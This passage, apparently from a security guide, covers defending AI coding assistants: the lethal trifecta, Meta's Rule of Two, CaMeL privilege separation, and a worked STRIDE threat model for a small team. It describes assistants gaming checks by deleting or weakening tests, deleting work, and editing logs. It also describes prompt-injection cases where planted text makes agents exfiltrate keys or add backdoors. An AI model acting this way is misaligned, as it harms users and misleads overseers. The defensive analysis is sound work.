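Permissions that are reasonable separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an assistant has all three, an attacker's text can lead it to read private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

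An MCP server for GitHub provided all three by itself. It could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. In another case Willison collected, researchers planted text in an online integration guide, and Google's Antigravity editor then gathered credentials and code from the workspace and sent them out through its browser.

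Willison points out that vendors have usually fixed such attacks by closing the route through which data leaves, but they can't do this for every set of tools a user puts together. He also distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep trying until one gets through. He advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an assistant should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

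- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the assistant. Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because "changes state" covers deleting a database as well as leaking one. But the protection depends on what counts as sensitive. If a developer decides that a public library's repository isn't sensitive, the rule permits an assistant to read strangers' bug reports and change the library's code. Text planted in a bug report could then lead the assistant to add a backdoor, even if it has no access to private data.

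Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't deal with an assistant's own mistakes. An assistant with properties B and C can still misunderstand a trusted developer's request and delete something important. Supervision can fail too, and Meta gives the example of a user who confirms a warning without reading it.

Ordinary coding tasks often need all three properties. Suppose a company wants to upgrade an open-source library in a private project. The assistant reads release notes and source code written by strangers (A), works on the company's code (B), and downloads packages and uploads a change (C).

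Meta's example of an internal coding assistant removes A by filtering everything the model reads by author, and people review material that the filter wrongly excludes. This could work for code written inside one company, but it suits the upgrade poorly because outsiders wrote the new library.

Splitting the task into two sessions works better. In the first, the assistant can use the internet but can't see the company's code. It reads the release notes and lists the changes that could break something. An ordinary script then downloads the chosen version. In the second session, the assistant edits and tests the private project with the network off. The developer then reviews the change and uploads it.

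Starting a new session clears the model's context, but the list from the first session may carry planted text into the second, and so may the new library's code and error messages. The second session therefore has A and B, but it lacks C, so the company's code is safe from theft. The assistant could still write something harmful into the project, which the developer has to catch in review before the code runs anywhere with wider access.

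Meta also describes doing this within one session through a one-way switch. The assistant begins with internet access and loses it before opening internal systems. Nobody may turn the network back on in that session, since the model's context now contains private data. This blocks some useful work, such as looking up an unfamiliar error when a test fails. The developer can take the error message to another session that has internet access, but should first check the message for private data.

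### CaMeL: planning before reading

Even when sessions are split, one model can still read a stranger's text and decide what to do next. Some designs give those jobs to separate models. An early version is the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison described in 2023. A quarantined model, which can't take actions, reads the untrusted text, and its answers go into variables. A privileged model chooses the actions and can pass those variables along, but it never sees their contents or any other untrusted text.

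CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops this into a complete system. Suppose a developer asks an assistant to find the error message in the newest public issue and post it in the team's chat. CaMeL would work roughly like this:

1. The privileged model sees the developer's request and the available tools, but not the issue. It writes a short program: get the newest issue, extract the error message, post the message to the team's chat.
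2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and stores the issue's text in a variable.
3. The quarantined model reads the text and returns the error message. It has no tools, so it can't act on an instruction in the issue.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from. Before it posts the message, it checks this record against a security policy.

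If the issue tells the assistant to upload an SSH key, the key isn't uploaded, because the program has no step that opens it. The privileged model fixed the sequence of actions before any outside text could influence it. The policy also covers data that the developer's own request puts at risk. For example, it can block posting a value from a private file to a public page.

In CaMeL, a capability is information that travels with each value and helps determine where that value may go. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, it grants no access by itself.

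An attacker can still influence the values. The issue's author could make the quarantined model return a false error message, and the program would post it. According to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), CaMeL reduced the success rate of one kind of data-corrupting attack from 49.1% to about 23%.

The measured loss of usefulness varies greatly. Sharma and colleagues found that with Claude Sonnet 5, CaMeL reduced the number of completed AgentDojo tasks from 84 (86.6%) to 63 (64.9%). With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate fell only from 77.3% to 73.2%. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured a fall from 61.9% to 30.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had cut CaMeL's maximum number of attempts from ten to three, which accounts for part of the difference, though they cite a rate of only about 35% from the original CaMeL paper. In their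 test, CaMeL also reduced the attack success rate from 41.5% to zero.

Some of this loss comes from refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that CaMeL refused about 41% of the calls that a task was entitled to make but didn't strictly need. It also refused to raise the rent payment as the user had asked. The policy probably blocked the change because the new amount came from the landlord's notice, a file in which an attacker could have planted text. The refusal fits CaMeL's purpose, but the user would still have to change the payment by hand.

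### Tests on bug fixing

CaMeL is hard to apply to coding because its privileged model has to write its program before the assistant has read any errors or files. To fix a failing test, an assistant has to read the error before it knows which file to open, and that file may show that the fault is elsewhere. The privileged model could leave the repair to the quarantined model, but the next step would then run code written by a model that had read untrusted text. Hu and colleagues also regard planning first as unsuitable for long software tasks, and they tested CaMeL only on AgentDojo.

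One test of a stricter separation used 232 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from open-source projects. The privileged model could change the code but got no information from the bug report. It solved none of the tasks, which is unsurprising because it had to guess what was wrong in projects that can have thousands of files.

The privileged model therefore needs some information from the report. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) restricts that information to numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from fixed lists. A quarantined model reads the bug report and explores a copy of the project, then returns a category such as "off-by-one bug", the expected size of the repair, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. Files are identified by number so that a filename can't carry a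 message.

A separate planner uses these values and a clean copy of the project to write three possible repair plans. Another quarantined model, which has seen the report, picks one by number. The privileged model then carries out that plan on another clean copy, without receiving any free text from the report.

In a test with GPT-5.2 on 180 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the ordinary assistant fixed 68.3% of the bugs and the protected one 45.0%. An attack requesting an unrelated extra file succeeded in 98.9% of runs against the ordinary assistant and in none against the protected one. The restricted values can't carry an instruction, so the security doesn't depend on the model refusing one. An attacker could still mislead the quarantined model into pointing at the wrong code. The design also needs a suitable set of values for each kind of task, and Jacob and colleagues tested extensively before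 settling on this set.

*Twin Agent* recovers the lost usefulness by giving up this guarantee. An Explore Agent reads the bug report and the project, and can send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters at each step. The Safe Agent edits files and runs commands but never sees the report. Because the Explore Agent can see what has happened so far, each hint needs to contain only what the Safe Agent needs next. A detector also checks each hint for planted instructions.

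With GPT-5.2, this design fixed 62.5% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for the ordinary assistant, at about twice the cost. The standard attacks succeeded in 97.0% of runs against the ordinary assistant and in none against the new design. Hu and colleagues then wrote attacks specifically for the new design. When they tested the Explore Agent separately, they could always make it pass on a hint of their choice. In the full test, 11 of 232 attacks (4.7%) succeeded. When they repeated those 11 cases five times each, none succeeded, so the earlier successes seem to have been partly due to chance.

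The researchers argue that strong models are hard to mislead with short messages. This describes current models and attacks, and 100 characters is enough for a destructive shell command. A developer who needs a firm guarantee has better reason to choose Jacob and colleagues' design, despite the 23-point loss. If someone will review the work closely and it involves no valuable credentials, the longer hints may be a reasonable trade-off.

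Both tests treated only the bug report as untrusted. In the cloned library, the stranger's text may be in a source comment or in test output. In both designs, the model that can act reads comments and test output, so neither design would protect the developer there. An assistant running under a separate account with no keys and no network access could still follow the planted text, but it would have little to steal and no way to send it out.

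## How is a threat model of AI-assisted development made?

Sandboxes, separate accounts and protected branches all take time to set up, and few teams will adopt every safeguard at once. A threat model helps a team choose among them. It is a written account of what the team wants to protect and from whom, where attacks could enter, and what it will do about each one.

Most modern methods follow four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, worked out between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, words them like this:

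1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

People often change the opening question to "What are we building?" Shostack objects on practical grounds, because "building" suggests that the team must analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. With his wording, a team can limit the model to this week's work, which for a coding assistant might be a single kind of request.

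### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

Teams often answer the opening question with a data-flow diagram. It has four elements: external entities (people or systems outside the team's control), processes (running programs), data stores (such as files and databases) and data flows, drawn as arrows. The team then marks each trust boundary as a line through the arrows that cross it.

STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, helps with the second question. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it at Microsoft in 1999, and according to Infosecurity Magazine, the company popularised it through a book in 2004. The examples here come from work with coding assistants.

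- Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else, as when an attacker publishes a package under a name that developers will mistake for another.
- Tampering is changing data or code without permission, for example by adding a line to the assistant's rules file.
- Repudiation is denying an action when no record can prove who took it.
- Information disclosure is exposing data to someone who shouldn't have it, such as an SSH key.
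- Denial of service makes something unavailable. Deleting a project counts, as does flooding a server.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining rights that one shouldn't have. A stranger's code does this when it runs under the developer's account.

The team goes through the diagram and asks which of STRIDE's six kinds of threat could occur at each element. It can use STRIDE's suggestions about which kinds to consider for each type of element, such as information disclosure for data stores. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation that found STRIDE fairly time-consuming and prone to missing threats.

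### A team of five

Suppose a team of five runs an online booking service that depends on an open-source library. One of them clones the library and asks an assistant to "fix the failing test". The team will then use the corrected copy in its service.

At the start, the assistant runs on the developer's laptop under the developer's account, without a sandbox. A classifier approves most of its commands. An MCP server on the laptop connects the assistant to the team's issue tracker, where customers also report problems. The team's build server tests every proposed change. One other person must approve each change before release, but often reads only the summary.

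Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes between teams that train a model, teams that operate someone else's model, and teams that call one through a vendor's service. This team only calls a model, so it can't inspect the training data. It records "someone has poisoned the model in training" as an accepted risk and spends no time on attacks that only the vendor could prevent.

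The team lists what it wants to protect:

- the SSH keys and cloud logins on the laptop, which also open the production database
- customers' details, in that database and in the issue tracker
- the private source code in other folders
- work that exists only on the laptop
- the correctness of the code it releases, including the tests that are supposed to show this

Next, the team lists possible attackers. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) considers anyone who can write or rename files in a project that the victim later opens. This could be a malicious maintainer, an outside contributor, or someone who has compromised one of the project's dependencies. The team adds a stranger posing as a customer in the issue tracker and whoever controls the next update of the MCP server. It leaves out a laptop thief because disk encryption deals with that case.

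Accidents need their own list, since STRIDE's categories mostly bring attackers to mind. The model may misread the request, delete a test it can't fix, or suggest a package that doesn't exist. The developer may run the assistant in the wrong folder or approve a change without reading it, and a test may print a password.

### Where the data flows

The team's diagram has nine arrows.

| From and to | What passes | Trust boundary |
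|---|---|---|
| Library's public server to the workspace | Code, tests, standing instructions for assistants | Strangers' files enter the laptop |
| Developer to assistant | The request and some approvals | A person gives authority to a program |
| Workspace to assistant | File contents, including comments | Strangers' text enters the prompt |
| Issue tracker to assistant, through the MCP server | Bug reports | Outsiders' text enters the prompt |
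| Assistant to model provider and back | Prompts go out, tool calls come back | The laptop meets another company's machines |
| Assistant to shell | Commands | The model's output becomes action on the host |
| Shell commands to the rest of the home directory | Keys, private code | None |
| Shell commands to the internet and back | Packages come in, any data can go out | The laptop meets the public network |
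| Workspace to the code-hosting site and build server | The finished change | One laptop's files reach the whole team |

The arrow without a boundary matters most because it connects a stranger's code to the team's keys when the library's tests run, and nothing checks what passes between them. A team that had only listed security products might have missed this.

### Ten threats

The team now scores each threat's likelihood and harm from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means the team would be surprised to see the threat within a year, and 5 means the team expects to see it several times in that period. A harm of 1 means a few lost minutes, and 5 means stolen customer data or production access. Risk is likelihood multiplied by harm. These scores are illustrative judgements for an invented team, not measurements.

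The likelihood and harm columns describe the starting set-up. The last column gives the risk that remains after the control.

| Threat | STRIDE class | Likelihood | Harm | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the library's tests steals keys when the tests run | Elevation of privilege | 3 | 5 | Sandbox | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Assistant deletes or weakens a test so that the others pass | Tampering | 4 | 3 | Second person reads every changed test | 2 × 3 = 6 |
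| Planted text makes the assistant send out keys | Information disclosure | 2 | 5 | Sandbox | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Assistant deletes work that exists only on the laptop | Denial of service | 3 | 3 | Upload work before each session | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Planted text makes the assistant add a lasting instruction to its rules file | Tampering | 2 | 4 | Sandbox | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Assistant changes the build server's instructions unasked, and the reviewer misses it | Tampering | 2 | 4 | Named reviewer for those files | 1 × 4 = 4 |
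| A test prints a password, which goes to the model provider | Information disclosure | 4 | 2 | Passwords that work only for testing | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Assistant installs a package whose name the model invented and an attacker registered | Spoofing | 2 | 4 | List of approved packages | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| After some damage, nobody can tell whether the developer or the assistant ran the command | Repudiation | 3 | 2 | Log stored off the laptop | 1 × 2 = 2 |
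| Malicious MCP server update copies customers' details from the tracker | Information disclosure | 1 | 5 | Turn the server off for this task | 0 |

Shostack lists four ways to handle a risk: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Most of the controls mitigate risks. Turning off the MCP server eliminates a threat, at least for this task, and doesn't hinder the work because fixing a library's test doesn't require the issue tracker. Teams tend to think of adding protections before removing things, so it helps to ask for every row whether something can be removed.

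The highest starting risk, at 15, applies to anyone who clones the library and runs its tests, with or without an assistant. The assistant makes it somewhat worse by running the tests sooner and more often, perhaps before anyone has looked at the code.

### How one control changes the ranking

Suppose the team has time for only one control this month and picks the sandbox. The sandbox hides everything in the home directory outside the workspace, allows connections only to the package registry, and blocks writes to configuration files. Some products' sandboxes cover only shell commands, so the team also applies the same rules to the assistant's built-in tools.

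| Threat | Before | With the sandbox only |
|---|---|---|
| Test code steals keys | 15 | 5 |
| Assistant deletes or weakens a test | 12 | 12 |
| Planted text sends out keys | 10 | 5 |
| Assistant deletes work | 9 | 9 |
| Planted text changes the rules file | 8 | 4 |

The other five scores stay the same. Theft by test code falls from first place to joint seventh, and a weakened test is now the team's largest risk. A better sandbox wouldn't help with that, because the assistant has to be able to edit tests. The team should therefore spend its next free day on code review instead of replacing the sandbox with a virtual machine.

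A weakness of multiplying the scores is that a rare disaster and a daily nuisance can both come to 5. A team that couldn't survive the theft of its customers' data might still choose the virtual machine, and it should explain this in the model rather than adjust the numbers to support its choice.

The likelihoods are also uncertain, especially for planted text, since nobody knows how often developers encounter it. The team can check whether this uncertainty affects its decision by trying different values. If key theft through planted text had a likelihood of 1, its risk would be 5 and theft by test code would still rank first. With a likelihood of 4, its risk would rise to 20 and it would rank first instead. The sandbox reduces both risks, so it is the right first control in either case.

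People can agree on such ratings if they have a detailed guide. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analysed a protocol that AI shopping assistants use to make payments. One rater scored the threats, and then eight independent raters each assessed 15 threats on 21 factors. Their answers gave the same severity band as the original in 111 of 120 ratings. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.80, where 1 is perfect, with an uncertainty range of 0.52 to 0.98. Raters can still agree on an incorrect rating if they share a mistaken belief about what attackers do.

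### What the assistant changes in the method

STRIDE dates from a time when analysts could usually work out what a program would do with a given input. An AI model may respond differently to the same input, so Microsoft now tells teams to consider ranges of behaviour, including rare but severe failures. A team can state as fact in its threat model that the sandbox blocks deletion outside the workspace, but not that the assistant asks before deleting files, even if it has done so before. The team should assume that the assistant may at some point try anything its tools allow.

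In *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a version of the method for AI systems, analysts mark "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the diagram. The label is useful if it stops a team from drawing a boundary that relies on a model's refusal the same way as a stronger one enforced by an operating system. In the booking team's diagram, the boundary between the workspace and the prompt is the weaker kind, because only the model's training keeps it from treating a comment as an instruction.

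The diagram also needs arrows for more kinds of text than it used to, because any text that reaches the model may contain commands as well as data. An analyst in 2015 could have left out error messages, since only people read them. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, now lists them in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* among the places where an attacker can put instructions for an assistant, along with release notes, review comments and the results of MCP tools.

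This makes STRIDE's classes harder to apply. If a comment in the library leads the assistant to send out a key, four of the six classes fit: tampering, because someone altered a file; spoofing, because the text posed as a request from the developer; elevation of privilege, because a stranger gained the developer's rights; and information disclosure, because the key left the laptop. Aviv and colleagues had a similar problem when classifying threats and assigned each one to the part of the system that failed first. Teams often waste threat-modelling sessions arguing about the class, but for a small team the choice hardly matters as long as someone writes the threat down once and gives it a control.

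The assistant's output also becomes input for other programs. The assistant edits a file, the build server reads it, and the resulting product reaches customers. Each step may seem acceptable when the team examines it separately, even if the combination is unsafe. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this in a test payment system, with an attack that needed two flaws. First, a merchant's tool received some requests meant for an official tool because their names were nearly identical. This revealed only transaction numbers, which were of little use alone. But another component trusted any caller on that channel, so the merchant could use the numbers to make it perform operations reserved for someone else.

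OWASP applies the same reasoning to several assistants working together, and recommends treating each assistant's output as untrusted input for the next. The booking team should follow each arrow until it reaches something important, even if that lies outside the original diagram.

Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* argues that an assistant is hard to classify as a single element of the diagram, because it is a process that also stores data, passes data along and acts like a person. The security company suggests treating it as a potential insider threat, which means asking the same questions about it as about an employee who has a laptop and makes bad decisions.

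### What OWASP's cheat sheet and list add

STRIDE is a list of six categories of threat, and a team has to think of the specific threats in each. The booking team easily thought of threats involving keys and passwords, because those are familiar. It took three of its ten threats from OWASP's cheat sheet: a weakened test, an unrequested change to the build server and an invented package.

The cheat sheet is especially good on threats without an attacker. It describes assistants that make a test suite pass by deleting tests, loosening what they check, or replacing the code under test with a stand-in. It also warns that reviewers may look for the change they expected and miss edits elsewhere. It calls this the most common review failure in such work but gives no figures. STRIDE has no category for an assistant doing a task badly when the check on its work is too weak, and calling this tampering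 is a bit forced.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is a separate, broader list of ten risks. The table compares these risks with the booking team's model.

| OWASP's entry | In the team's model? |
|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Yes, planted text that sends out keys |
| Tool Misuse | Yes, deleted work |
| Identity & Privilege Abuse | Yes, the keys in the developer's account |
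| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Yes, the MCP update and the invented package |
| Unexpected Code Execution | Yes, the library's tests |
| Memory & Context Poisoning | Yes, the changed rules file |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Not applicable with one assistant |
| Cascading Failures | No |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | No |
| Rogue Agents | Partly, the weakened test |

The comparison exposes two gaps. The team hadn't considered how far a bad change could spread once in the product. It had also relied on a second person to catch weakened tests, but the assistant writes the summary that person reads. OWASP's entry on human trust covers confident explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. The team can improve this control by having the reviewer read the changed files before the summary.

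Aikido highlights another idea in the list, "least agency", which means giving an assistant only as much autonomy as a safe, limited task requires. This goes a little further than least privilege. If two assistants have the same access to a project, one that works unattended for three hours can do much more before anyone notices than one that stops after each change.

OWASP illustrates most of its entries with real incidents, but these don't show how often each threat occurs. It cites the tampered Amazon Q extension as an example of tools producing destructive results, though Amazon says the attack failed. It lists the Replit deletion under "Rogue Agents", along with concealment and self-directed action. A more ordinary explanation for the deletion is that the assistant had write access it didn't need.

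### What ATLAS and MAESTRO add

Besides ATT&CK, MITRE keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems organised into tactics (an attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (the ways of achieving them). According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, ATLAS had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies by November 2025, up from 15 tactics and 66 techniques a month earlier. Zenity, a security company whose products protect AI agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 entries about such agents.

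ATLAS is most useful for estimating likelihood. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a field that records how strong the evidence is for each technique. The rating "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research setting. A team could give such threats an initial likelihood of 1 or 2 and reserve higher scores for techniques that criminals have used.

Arranging techniques in order can also show where one control would stop several attacks. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an assistant that carries out tasks without continuous supervision, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques on which attackers depend. In the booking team's model, attacks through test code and planted text reach the keys by different routes, but both must then send the keys out over the network, so one network rule lowers two of the highest scores.

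Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, recommends ATLAS for its vocabulary too. In the firm's experience, teams without shared terms overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

MAESTRO takes the most different approach. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published it through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Its name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome. The analyst goes through seven layers instead of a diagram's arrows:

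1. Foundation models
2. Data operations
3. Agent frameworks
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
6. Security and compliance
7. Agent ecosystem

Each layer has its own list of threats, and the analyst also considers how the layers affect one another. The fifth layer is the useful one for the booking team because it includes attackers who alter monitoring data to hide what they have done. If the team had kept its command log in the workspace, the assistant could have edited it, so there is good reason to store it elsewhere. Other entries, such as fake marketplace reviews or manipulated prices, don't apply to five people with one assistant.

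Huang argues that STRIDE doesn't address poisoned training data, attacks designed to fool a model, unpredictable decisions or groups of assistants that interact. STRIDE doesn't prompt analysts to look for these threats, but its categories may cover some of them. Poisoning data is a form of tampering, for example, and an analyst who knows about it can file it there. So the disagreement is partly about whether a method should help people discover threats or only classify the ones they know. A security specialist may need only the six category names, but a developer who has never heard of prompt injection won't discover it from the word "tampering".

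MAESTRO is also still changing. Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which has ten layers in three groups, went out for open peer review in June. Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO* describes the framework as a complement to OWASP's agentic threat list, and Bishop Fox expects people to use it together with STRIDE.

A team of five would probably get most of the benefit from one diagram, STRIDE and OWASP's cheat sheet, which is specific to the team's work and short enough to read in one sitting. ATLAS is useful when people disagree about whether an attack is realistic. MAESTRO makes more sense for a company that builds its own system out of many assistants.

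### Do the newer methods catch more threats?

Two studies from 2026 bear on this, though neither involves coding assistants.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three methods, designed by other researchers for AI systems, on a small company's program that reads customers' emails with a language model and writes market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's older list of ten risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant.

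| Method | Approach | Relevant risks found |
|---|---|---|
| AI-as-a-Service framework | STRIDE-based lists for data, model, environment and process | 3 of 9 |
| ADMIn | Attacks on datasets, models and inputs | 4 of 9 |
| ThreatFinderAI | Software that draws on ATLAS and other catalogues | 4 of 9 |

Of the three methods, only the one based on STRIDE missed prompt injection. All three missed supply-chain weaknesses and "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model too much freedom to act. Those two gaps would be serious in a threat model of a coding assistant, because installed packages and unsupervised commands cause much of the danger.

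Seven members of the company's development team rated ThreatFinderAI highest, and one said prompt injection "was a real eye-opener", but they had only read a report on the results and hadn't used the methods. The researchers studied one system and matched the findings to OWASP risks themselves, so the counts could change if they studied another system or someone else did the matching.

Aviv and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using a list of 48 threats to the payment protocol that they had compiled with MAESTRO. They gave descriptions of the same system to STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis, and ran it once for each of five system configurations. It produced 124 threat scenarios, which together covered 19 of the 48 threats fully and 13 partly. None of the scenarios described a threat that was missing from the MAESTRO list. Two outside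 reviewers confirmed that the 16 threats that STRIDE-GPT missed were real and distinct.

The comparison was uneven, so MAESTRO's apparent clear win may overstate its advantage over STRIDE. A research team had put far more effort into its own list than five automatic runs of a program require, and a person using STRIDE for the same length of time might have found much more. STRIDE-GPT's misses also don't follow STRIDE's categories very closely. It found 8 of 9 threats in which an action was attributed to the wrong authority, but only 3 of 7 about missing or misleading records, even though STRIDE covers such problems in one of its six classes, repudiation.

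Both studies suggest that the booking team can start with an automatic STRIDE run, which takes little effort but may miss a third or more of the threats. Checking the result against another list is worthwhile whichever method the team uses first.

### Checking the result

The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a joint statement by practitioners, changes the last of the four questions to "Did we do a good enough job?" The new wording may encourage beginners who would otherwise never finish. Shostack, who worked on the manifesto, keeps the original because it is hard to say what is good enough in the long run. He also suggests asking people whether they would do it again, since a team that found threat modelling useless will quietly drop it.

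Some checks are mechanical. Every arrow that crosses a trust boundary should have at least one threat, every threat should have a control or a note accepting it, and every control should have a person who will set it up. Nobody has yet written the booking team's list of approved packages, so the remaining risk for invented packages stays at 8 and will fall to 4 only when someone does.

The team should also test whether the controls work. It could put a fake key in the home directory and add a harmless instruction to a copy of the library, telling the assistant to read the key. If the assistant ignores the instruction, this is only weak evidence that the setup is safe. If the instruction would succeed in one run out of 20, and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails in all of ten test runs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The team would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed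 at least once.

Testing the sandbox is much easier than testing the model's behaviour. The developer runs an ordinary command inside the sandbox that tries to open the fake key. The operating system applies the same rule each time, so one attempt shows whether the rule works for that file and that kind of access. Teams with little time should therefore test the limits around the model first.

Different kinds of test also find different faults. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner with three parts. One examines code and settings, another compares what different components expect, and the third attacks a test copy. In 18 cases with known threats, each part found at least one threat that the other two missed, and all three missed four cases. For the booking team, reading the settings and trying a fake attack are both worthwhile, but passing both doesn't prove the set-up is safe.

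### When to revise the model

Microsoft rightly calls threat modelling for AI an ongoing way of working rather than a one-time checklist, but a team also needs to know when to repeat the analysis. Aviv and colleagues use a more exact rule, under which a changed set-up needs its own analysis if the change adds a trust boundary between roles, a new place where parts share data, a new place where tools run, or a new path by which one compromised part can reach others.

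Adding an MCP server meets this test, and so does running the assistant on the build server, where a stranger's proposed change could trigger it with nobody watching. But the rule would miss important changes that don't alter the diagram. If a developer lets the assistant run any Python command without approval, the arrows stay the same, but several threats become more likely.

Editing a few sentences of an assistant's instructions can be enough to weaken a safeguard. In one of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, a shopping assistant had to warn the user whenever a payment limit was higher than the user had asked for. Someone reworded its instructions, without changing any code, so that it accepted exceptions the circumstances seemed to justify. A merchant then gave a reason for an exception, and a user who wanted to spend at most $50 on a camera authorised $80.

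*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) analyses AI-assisted programming in terms of information, authority and autonomy, and these also work as a quick test for changes. The booking team should reopen its model if the assistant will:

- read text from a new source, such as another MCP server, a public issue tracker or a second assistant
- gain new access, such as a cloud login that someone has added to the laptop
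- do more without a person, because of wider auto-approval or longer unattended sessions
- work under different rules, after an edit to its standing instructions or an update that changes the product's defaults

The team doesn't have to start again each time. When it adds an MCP server, it draws the new arrows on the diagram and asks the four questions about those. When it widens auto-approval, it keeps the diagram and reviews the scores. If the five people decided that changes to tests no longer needed a second reader, the likelihood of a weakened test would rise from 2 back to 4 and the risk from 6 back to 12, again the largest on the list.

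## Who requires threat modelling, and should it be mandatory?

The booking team chose to write a threat model of the assistant on its developer's laptop. Several sets of rules and advice cover threat modelling, but none legally requires the team to do this.

| Rules or advice | Status | What they call for | What the analysis covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, 2004 | Company rule | Threat model | Microsoft's own products |
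| Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, 2022 | Advice | Some form of risk modelling | The software a team produces |
| UK code of practice, January 2025, and the European standard based on it, December 2025 | Voluntary | Analysis of threats, repeated when settings change | AI systems that an organisation makes or uses |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024 | Law | Risk assessment | Products that a company sells |
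| Joint advice from six national cyber security agencies, May 2026 | Advice | Threat modelling before deployment | AI agents that an organisation deploys |

The UK code and the agencies' advice probably do reach the laptop, but nobody has to follow them.

### Threat models and risk assessments

A duty to assess risks is different from a duty to write a threat model, but the two are easy to confuse because the terms overlap. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from the web standards body W3C treats threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence. *Tactical Threat* (2017), a guide from the industry association SAFECode, notes that some threat-modelling methods only identify threats, while others also rate their likelihood and consequences.

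The booking team did both. A company could instead rate "theft of credentials" as a high risk without tracing how a library's test code reaches the SSH keys. That would be a risk assessment of sorts, but it would miss the unguarded arrow that mattered most in the team's diagram.

### Microsoft and NIST

Microsoft created its Security Development Lifecycle in 2004, according to its *Sharing Security for Developers Industrywide* (2008). All the company's development teams must follow it, and Microsoft describes mandatory checks and approvals in each of the five main phases. Microsoft's *Learn about security and privacy by design* explains that teams build a threat model once a product's design has clear security and privacy requirements. Other organisations have no such duty, and Microsoft tells them to use common sense and pick the parts that suit their resources.

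The current version of NIST's framework, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, February 2022), is advice for anyone who writes software. Its practice *PW.1* recommends risk modelling "such as threat modeling, attack modeling, or attack surface mapping". A team could follow this advice by mapping the places where an attacker could get in, without writing a threat model.

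That practice concerns the finished software. Chainguard's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Table, NIST SP 800-218* lists another task, identifying and documenting security requirements, for the tools and machines used to write it. A coding assistant fits reasonably well among those tools. A team could meet this task by writing down that the assistant must run in a sandbox, without analysing any threats.

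*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft update that is likewise voluntary for organisations outside government. However, customers can make advice binding by writing it into a contract, and the draft encourages buyers to state their requirements in the framework's terms. Dark Reading's *NIST Brings Threat Modeling into the Spotlight* reports that threat modelling also comes first in the minimum standard NIST recommends for software used by the US government.

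NIST's companion document for generative AI, SP 800-218A, covers building AI models, not using an assistant to write other software. NIST's planned "control overlays" may be more relevant. Each adapts security measures from NIST's general catalogue to one kind of system. Digital Health Insights, a trade site, gives coding assistants as an example of what the overlay for single agents would cover. In August 2026, NIST still listed that overlay among its proposed use cases.

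### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls organisations that create or adapt AI systems "Developers" and companies that run someone else's AI in their own infrastructure "System Operators". The booking team is probably an operator, because the code gives software vendors that only use third-party AI in-house as an example. Someone who works alone may count only as an end-user, and the code's principle on evaluating threats applies mainly to developers and operators.

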